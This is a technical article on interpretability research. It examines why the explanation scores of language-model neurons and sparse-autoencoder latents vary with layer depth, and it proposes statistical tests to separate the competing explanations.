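Multiplying activations by a random matrix leaves the same few features active but gives them new directions, which an autoencoder can learn. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a small random MLP made them, if anything, easier to describe with a few active latents. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

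Most of what survives seems to be the token's identity. One latent in layer 20 of a random Pythia 6.9B fires on "Stark", whether the text is about Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Scores may fall with depth in the smaller random models because each layer mixes in more of the surrounding text, which makes the token harder to recover, though Heap and colleagues don't test this.

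To find out whether trained and random models get similar scores from similar latents, they calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens in the passages that activate it most. The "Stark" latent has an entropy of zero if it fires only on "Stark". This entropy rises with depth in trained models. It is generally lower in the random versions, whose latents don't become more complex in later layers.

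The relation between entropy and scores also differs between random and trained models. In random models, latents that fire on many tokens generally have poor explanations, while in trained Pythia 6.9B some such latents have good ones. Training therefore changes what latents respond to, but the average score doesn't show this, because the same average could come from simple latents in one model and abstract latents with clear themes in the other.

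So the experiment doesn't rule out that the layers of trained models have distinct functions, or that those functions sometimes affect scores. Training might make a layer's features more abstract, which would lower its score, but also cleaner, which would offset the loss. The random versions were also not entirely free of training, since two of them kept the mean and variance of the trained weights. Those two resembled the trained model more closely than the version from before training did. Finally, the experiment covers only residual stream latents in Pythia. Nobody has run this control on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, where the decline is clearest.

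### One layer, several dictionaries

Changing the dictionary can change a layer's score considerably, although the layer itself stays the same. In their blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found little difference between transcoders and autoencoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used about 500 latents per dictionary and found a clear one. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map of the MLP's input:

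$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The table gives scores in percent for dictionaries with 32 active latents per token. The autoencoders are trained on the output of the same MLPs.

| Model | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder |
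|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

Ordinary transcoders, tested only on Pythia 160M, scored nearly as well as skip transcoders. Transcoders' advantage over autoencoders may not be purely a matter of measurement, because a transcoder's latents respond to the MLP's input and an autoencoder's to its output. A dictionary creates a gradient across layers only if it works better at some depths than at others, so an advantage that is the same in every layer would raise the whole curve without changing its shape.

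Reconstruction quality varies with depth. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the autoencoders in the same study account for 93% of the variance of the MLP's output at layer 0, 58% at layer 6 and 71% at layer 14. A dictionary that reconstructs a layer's output poorly may miss features the layer uses or merge several into one latent, and either should lower scores.

Heap and colleagues provide some evidence that training dictionaries poorly can make scores decline with depth. Their standard dictionaries for Pythia 1B, trained on 100 million tokens, show no overall decline. When they trained dictionaries on only one million tokens, reconstruction got much worse. Scores fell slightly in the earliest layers and then declined sharply with depth. But poor reconstruction alone can't be the cause, because very small dictionaries with only four active latents per token also reconstructed the activations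 poorly and still scored close to the standard ones.

Dictionary width and location have smaller effects. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with 131,000 latents and 0.73 with 16,000. In Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream latents scored 0.81 and MLP latents 0.79. Two layers that are equally easy to explain could therefore get slightly different scores if one has a wider dictionary, or if one is scored on the residual stream and the other on an MLP.

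A dictionary also depends on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine autoencoders on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared between two autoencoders if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of a single latent in the other, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two of the autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents.

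Latents that occur in more of the nine autoencoders have higher detection scores on average, but many that occur in only one are still easy to explain. One that fires on definite articles and other common words in legal text scored 0.91, while its closest counterpart in another autoencoder scored 0.46. The overlap between autoencoders is nearly constant through the middle layers of Pythia 160M and lower in the earlier layers and the last one. A random sample should therefore include more latents that occur in few autoencoders in those layers, which would lower their average score.

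This could contribute to the low early scores in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, if the overlap between training runs varies with depth in the same way in those models. But that overlap can't directly determine scores, since widening a dictionary reduces it yet tends to raise scores.

Many of a dictionary's latents may score well even if the dictionary is not trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers froze parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. When they froze the encoder, so that each latent responded to a random direction, roughly 30% of the latents still had explanation scores above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues tested a fully untrained autoencoder, which did much worse, with a median fuzzing score of 0.55. The two studies score explanations differently, so it is unclear how much the partial training helped.

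### How often units fire

Layers can also differ in how often their units fire. In the invented example below, two layers differ only in their mix of firing frequencies. Units that fire equally often are equally easy to explain in either layer.

| How often the unit fires | Average score in both layers | Share of layer A | Share of layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than once in 10,000 tokens | 0.85 | 60% | 20% |
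| Once in 10,000 to once in 100 | 0.75 | 30% | 40% |
| More than once in 100 | 0.55 | 10% | 40% |

Layer A's average is $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.79$, and layer B's is 0.69. Layer B would also score 0.79 if it had layer A's mix of frequencies, but anyone comparing only the averages would conclude that layer B is harder to explain.

The average frequency at which a dictionary's latents fire is the number active on an average token divided by the total number. In the 131,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 52 latents are active per token at layer 12 and 30 at layer 13. The average latent therefore fires 1.7 times as often at layer 12, although adjacent layers probably do similar work.

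Differences in sparsity of this size don't seem to matter much, however, since scores in the same dictionaries stay about level after the first few layers. They also don't explain the low scores at the start. Sparser latents are generally easier to explain, but layer 0 has only 30 active latents per token, as few as any layer. Sparsity doesn't obviously explain the dip that *SAEExplainer* found halfway through this model either. At the five layers it sampled, the 16,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues list have between 33 and 38 active latents per token, though *SAEExplainer* may have used different versions.

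Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are the extreme case. They are hard to explain from their activations and hard to test. If a latent fired independently on 10% of tokens, only about 3% ($0.9^{32}$) of 32-token passages would contain no activation, so the non-activating passages in a detection test would be an unusual sample of text.

Dense latents are rare enough that they should barely affect the average score of a random sample. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives figures implying that about 0.75% of latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. If these scored 0.3 below the others, the layer's average would fall by about 0.002. But in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, at least 12 dense latents would be active on an average token. Researchers who choose latents from those active in a particular sentence would therefore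 pick dense ones far more often and get a lower average from the same layer.

At the other extreme, some latents never fire in the sample, and a pipeline has to leave them out. An average of 15% of the latents in each of the 131,000-latent dictionaries never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the dictionaries' training data. The choice of text therefore affects which latents count towards a layer's score, but Paulo and colleagues found that the latents that fired were about as easy to explain on either text.

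### What the explainer and scorer can see

Paulo and colleagues found that making their 32-token passages somewhat longer or shorter had no significant effect on scores, but a somewhat longer passage is still too short for interpreting a latent whose meaning depends on a whole document.

The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to contain such latents. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12 whose meanings appear to change from text to text. In one text, one latent fires on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, they fire on healthcare and on a press conference. The researchers steered the model with each latent and asked a judge model which latent's activating passages the output resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when the passages came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. A pipeline that collects passages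 from many texts would probably label these latents as having no particular meaning. If such latents are common, this would lower scores in the middle layers.

Scores also depend on the kind of test. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" and similar verbs, and its explanation scores 0.90 by fuzzing but only 0.43 by detection. The scorer can easily match the marked verb to the explanation, but it can't use the explanation to identify which whole passages activate the latent. Latents for common words should therefore score worse on detection, and if early layers have more of these latents, detection scores should be low there. This can't fully explain the low early scores, though, because Paulo and colleagues also found them with fuzzing.

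Using a stronger language model also raises scores, up to a point. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version raised the median fuzzing score from 0.70 to 0.76, whether the model wrote or scored the explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the 70B model in either role, and human explanations scored about the same. In the intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, which uses no explanations, the 8B model found the odd passage only 27% of the time, compared with 65% for people. Both people and models did better when the passages came from a latent's strongest activations.

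A weak explainer or scorer should lower scores most for latents with abstract meanings. If these latents become more common with depth, scores from a weak model would decline across layers, and a stronger model would reduce or remove that decline. The published comparisons pool the layers, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Is frequency part of a layer's job?

Supporters of the stage view have a good reply to the frequency example. Layer B's units may fire more often because the layer tracks something that matters at every token, such as position in the sentence. If so, the layer's function lowers its score by raising firing frequency, and comparing only units of equal frequency would remove the effect that researchers were trying to measure.

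Sun and colleagues have evidence that density comes from the language model, not just from how the dictionary was trained. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared again.

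The kinds of dense latent also change with depth, roughly as the stage account predicts. Latents that track the position in a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the first ten layers, and those that seem to follow the current topic are in the middle. The number of dense latents rises sharply just before the unembedding, where many directly affect the output. One latent in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose logits it affects most begin with "R". Others in the same layer regulate the model's confidence, like the entropy neurons. Matching this layer to an earlier one by firing frequency would discard some of the latents that most clearly belong to the last stage.

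Matching can also mislead for other reasons. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared stable and unstable latents of a protein model and found that the difference in interpretability disappeared when the latents were matched by firing frequency. This happened because matching left frequently firing latents, nearly all of which were hard to interpret.

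Superposition may also depend on a layer's job. A layer that recognises phrases has far more features to represent than one that tracks a few topics, so each of its neurons will probably respond to more features. But researchers choose the dictionary's width, the amount of text they train it on, the explainer and the scorer, and they can keep these the same at every layer without hiding anything the layer does. If a trend in scores across layers disappears when they do, it wasn't evidence for stages.

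## Where the explanations disagree, and tests that would separate them

The stage view is that explanation scores change across layers because the layers do different jobs. The depth view, which follows from gradual refinement, is that a layer's relative depth is enough to predict its scores. The input–output view is that the scores change because tests cover only a unit's inputs or only its outputs. The measurement view is that they change because of superposition, dictionaries and scoring choices. These views disagree on four questions.

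| Question | Stage view | Depth view | Input–output view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do stage markers predict scores better than depth alone? | Yes | No | Yes, if they track the switch from detecting inputs to shaping outputs | Only if measurement conditions happen to follow them |
| Where do scores change? | Around stage boundaries | Gradually, at the same relative depth in every model | Where units make that switch | Where dictionaries or firing frequencies change |
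| Does the trend survive controls? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or only weakly |
| Does it reverse when researchers score outputs? | For prediction units, but not for units that regulate confidence | Possibly, because late units are closer to the output | Yes | Only on tests that favour units near the output |

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests stage markers against explanation scores. Some of the data for such a test already exist. Lad and colleagues measured markers in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B, and other researchers have scored units at several depths in each of these models. But those researchers used different tests and scored neurons in some models and latents in others, so pooling their results would not give a fair comparison.

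### Adding stage markers to relative depth

The most direct test of the first question compares two regressions. The simpler one predicts a unit's score from relative depth alone:

$$s_{im\ell} = a_m + f(d_{m\ell}) + e_{im\ell}$$

The other adds three stage markers:

$$s_{im\ell} = a_m + f(d_{m\ell}) + \beta_1 A_{m\ell} + \beta_2 K_{m\ell} + \beta_3 P_{m\ell} + e_{im\ell}$$

Here $s_{im\ell}$ is the score of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$ of model $m$, $a_m$ is the model's overall level, and $d_{m\ell}$ is the layer's relative depth. The function $f$ is a smooth curve with few adjustable parameters and is the same for every model. $A$ is the share of attention to the previous five tokens, $K$ is the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one, and $P$ is the share of the layer's neurons that are prediction neurons. The last term, $e$, is what the other terms don't explain.

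Earlier work on image networks has also related interpretability to other measurable properties. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) examined whether units are easier to interpret if their activations are sparse or concentrated in one part of the image.

Researchers would fit both regressions to a group of models, then use each to predict the scores in a model they had left out. They can't know the new model's overall level in advance, so they would subtract each model's average and compare only the shapes of the curves. The error for a held-out model with $L_m$ layers is

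$$E_m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L_m}\sum_{\ell}\left(\bar{s}_{m\ell} - \hat{s}_{m\ell}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{s}_{m\ell}$ is the layer's measured average and $\hat{s}_{m\ell}$ is the prediction. On the stage view, adding the markers should reduce this error in most held-out models. If depth is all that matters, they should make no difference or increase the error slightly, because the regression will have fitted accidental patterns in the other models.

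The markers have to be independent of the scores. Prediction-neuron density comes from the weights alone, but researchers should measure attention and KL divergence on text they don't use for scoring. They should also use input-side scores for the main comparison, because $K$, $P$ and some output-side scores depend on the unembedding matrix.

A negative result would be stronger evidence against these three markers than against stages in general. None of the three directly measures feature engineering, for example, so the accuracy of a word-in-context probe would be worth adding.

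### Why 24 to 40 layers are few data points

A model with 24 to 40 layers has tens of thousands of units to score, but each marker has only one value per layer, so a comparison across layers has only 24 to 40 data points. Scoring more units makes each layer's average more precise but doesn't add data points. For two autoencoders trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose report that the middle half of the detection scores lies between 0.62 and 0.80, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. The standard error of the layer's average is therefore about 0.013 with 100 latents and 0.004 with 1,000.

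These averages are also not independent, since each layer works on what the previous ones have written. Suppose that neighbouring layers' deviations from the smooth curve have a correlation of $\rho$, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further layer. For estimating an average, $n$ layers are then worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.8, 24 layers are worth about 2.7 and 40 layers about 4.4.

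The markers also follow depth closely. If a smooth curve over depth accounts for 95% of a marker's variation, the standard error of its coefficient is $\sqrt{1/(1-0.95)} \approx 4.5$ times what it would be for a marker unrelated to depth. More models of the same kind may not help much, because the markers probably change at similar relative depths in all of them. Csordás and colleagues found that layers of two independently trained Qwen models match best at the same relative depth. The test needs models in which the markers change at different relative depths.

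Researchers also have to hold out whole models. If they held out only layer 13, they could predict its score well by averaging the scores of layers 12 and 14, whatever caused the scores. If they held out random units, prediction would be even easier, because they could estimate a layer's average from its other units. Holding out a whole family at a time would be better still, since models in a family share much of their design and training. The sixteen models that Lad and colleagues studied come from only five families. If the markers were useless and equally likely to raise or lower the error, there would be a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, that they would lower it in all five families.

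### Two models of equal depth

We can test the stage view against the depth view by comparing two models that have the same number of layers but whose prediction neurons appear at different layers. In the invented example below, models A and B each have 24 layers, and prediction neurons appear at layer 10 in A and layer 16 in B.

Suppose prediction neurons appear around layer 13 in the models used to fit the regressions. Scores in those models stay at 0.75 up to that layer, fall by 0.02 per layer for five layers, and then level off at 0.65. The depth view predicts the same curve for A and B, while the stage view predicts that the fall starts at layer 10 in A and layer 16 in B.

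| | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth view, both models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Stage view, model A | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Stage view, model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Measured, model A | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Measured, model B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

With these measurements, the stage view's error is 0.010 for both models, while the depth view's error is 0.033 for A and 0.027 for B. Layer 15 is the most informative, because the stage view predicts a difference of 0.10 between the models there and the depth view predicts none. The measured difference is 0.08. Its standard error is about 0.018, given 100 units per layer and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

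If both curves had started to fall at layer 13, that would have favored the depth view. If the curves fall at different layers unrelated to the prediction neurons, researchers should check whether dictionary quality or how often units fire changes at those layers.

### Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia as a natural comparison

Existing models differ in how many prediction neurons they have. GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 all have 24 layers, so researchers can compare them layer by layer.

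If prediction and suppression neurons both scored 0.3 below the other neurons in their layer (an assumed figure), then at their reported densities they would lower a late layer's average score by roughly 0.02 in GPT-2, 0.02 to 0.04 in Pythia, and up to 0.12 in the Phi models that have the most of them. So if stages are the explanation, neuron scores should fall several times as far in Phi's late layers as in those of the other two families, whereas the falls should be similar in all three if depth is the explanation.

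Scoring Phi's neurons on the same test would also show how serious a problem GPT-2 XL's decline is for the stage view. If Phi's scores fell no further than GPT-2 XL's, prediction and suppression neurons could not be the main cause of the decline.

A larger fall in Phi would be weaker evidence, because the families differ in many other ways, including their training data and use of dropout. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 are a closer match because both have 1.3 billion parameters, and Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models. But Microsoft trained Phi-1 mainly to write Python code, so its neurons may score badly on ordinary web text at every depth. Researchers would therefore have to compare the shapes of the two curves, preferably on both code and prose.

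### Locating the change

Researchers can also look for the depth at which scores change without using the markers at all. One simple model lets the slope change once, at relative depth $\tau$:

$$\bar{s}_{\ell} = a + b\,d_\ell + c\,\max(0,\, d_\ell - \tau) + e_\ell$$

One test would be to estimate the depth $\tau$ from each model's scores, and separately find the depth at which its prediction neurons appear. On the stage view, $\tau$ should be larger in models whose prediction neurons appear later. On the depth view, $\tau$ should stay about the same wherever the prediction neurons appear.

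The fit gives a value for $\tau$ even if the true curve bends smoothly, so researchers should run the same procedure on simulated smooth curves with realistic noise. If the change is real, allowing for a change at $\tau$ should improve the fit more on the real data than on the simulated curves. Even then, the location of the change is better evidence than its sharpness, because Lad and colleagues accept that stages overlap and a gradual change wouldn't refute their account.

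An abrupt change in neuron scores would be more decisive, because the depth view doesn't predict one. Llama 3.1 70B would be a good model to test, since Csordás and colleagues found a sharp transition near its middle in how layers change the residual stream. If neuron scores also jumped within a few layers of that point, it would be hard to attribute the jump to depth alone.

This test requires scores from every layer, at least near the suspected boundary. The five layers per model in *SAEExplainer* and *From Input to Output* are too far apart to locate a boundary.

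### Controls for frequency and dictionary quality

To control for firing frequency, researchers can divide units into frequency bands and compare layers within each band. Jedryszek and Crook switched to this design, with three bands of 50 latents each, after a matched comparison failed in their protein model. A trend that appears in every band can't come only from differences in frequency. If the trend disappears within the bands, the result is ambiguous, because a layer's function may determine how often its units fire. Researchers should therefore report the trend with and without this control.

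The dictionaries should have the same width and be trained on the same text at every layer, and the regression should include how well each one reconstructs its layer's activations, to control for dictionary quality.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines massive activations, a few hidden-state values that are far larger than the rest. In one middle layer of each of eight models, the researchers let these values bypass the autoencoder and scored the 100 most important latents again. On Pythia 1.4B, the average score rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the scorer, and from 0.669 to 0.743 with their roles reversed. Scores also rose on GPT-2 but fell on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. An effect of this size could easily hide a difference between families. It could also produce a trend across layers if massive activations are stronger at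 some depths than at others.

The scores are noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. The study covers one layer per model, so it doesn't test depth, but it shows how much repetition a depth study would need.

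When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages for the same latents in Pythia 160M, only about 18% of the variance in detection scores reflected stable differences between latents. Averaging each latent's score over $k$ draws raises this share from $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, so ten draws would bring it to about 68%.

Averages over many latents are more stable. In the same model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Detection is therefore the safer test for comparing layers, and researchers should use the same text for every layer. Fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of variation in the study. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing when they found similar scores in trained and random transformers, so their comparison is worth repeating with detection. A trend across layers needs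 to be explained by what the layers have learned only if it differs between the trained and random transformers.

### Scoring both sides of the same units

Results conflict on whether the trend reverses when researchers score outputs rather than inputs. The first descriptions in *From Input to Output* fit a reversal in Gemma 2 2B, with input scores highest in layer 0 and output scores highest in layer 24. The drop in input scores came mostly from descriptions that were too broad. When text nearly fit the description but shouldn't have activated the latent, the latent stayed inactive 93.6% of the time in layer 0 and 73.6% in layer 24. Revising the descriptions raised the layer 24 figure to 94%.

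The same study's results for Qwen3 1.7B don't show a reversal. When the agent used the strategies it had learned on Gemma, both scores were lowest at layer 7 and highest at layer 27, the last layer. The input score was about 0.70 at layer 7 and 0.92 at layer 27. Each layer's figure comes from only 20 latents, but the same layers were lowest and highest when the agent started without those strategies.

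*SAEExplainer* found that output scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest near the end of the model. The low scores could mean that the effects of features in late layers are hard to describe, or that the explainer misses these effects because it was trained to describe accurately what triggers a feature, not what the feature does.

A fair test would score the same units on both their inputs and their outputs, at every layer, with the same number of attempts for each description. It would make every attempt even after a description had passed, and measure effects on prompts that the explainer hadn't been given. The input–output view predicts that input scores fall with depth while output scores rise. If both rise or both fall, testing only inputs or only outputs can't be the main reason for the trend. If the predicted pattern does appear, the two-model comparison could show whether it follows the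 prediction neurons or relative depth.

### Why deleting a layer is not a test of explainability

Deleting a layer shows how much the model's predictions depend on it, while an explanation score shows how well a description of one of the layer's units predicts what that unit does. A layer can be essential whether its units are easy or hard to describe. Deleting the first layer badly damages every model that Lad and colleagues tested this way, but early neurons have relatively high explanation scores in GPT-2 XL, while latents in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B have low ones.

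Scoring the remaining units after deleting a layer would not solve this. If researchers delete layer 10, layer 11 receives an unfamiliar input and its units may fire on different text, so their old explanations could score worse. A drop in scores would show that what activates layer 11's units depends on layer 10, but not whether layer 10's units were easy to describe.

To test the stage view by intervention, researchers would have to change what a layer does without changing its depth, then write and score new explanations. For example, they could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights on the same text, but train one to also predict the next token from its middle layers. Prediction neurons should then appear in earlier layers of that copy. Some of that shift might only mean that the unembedding matrix decodes the middle layers better, so the test would have to use input-side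 scores. If those scores also began to fall at an earlier layer, depth could not be the cause, because both copies would have the same number of layers.
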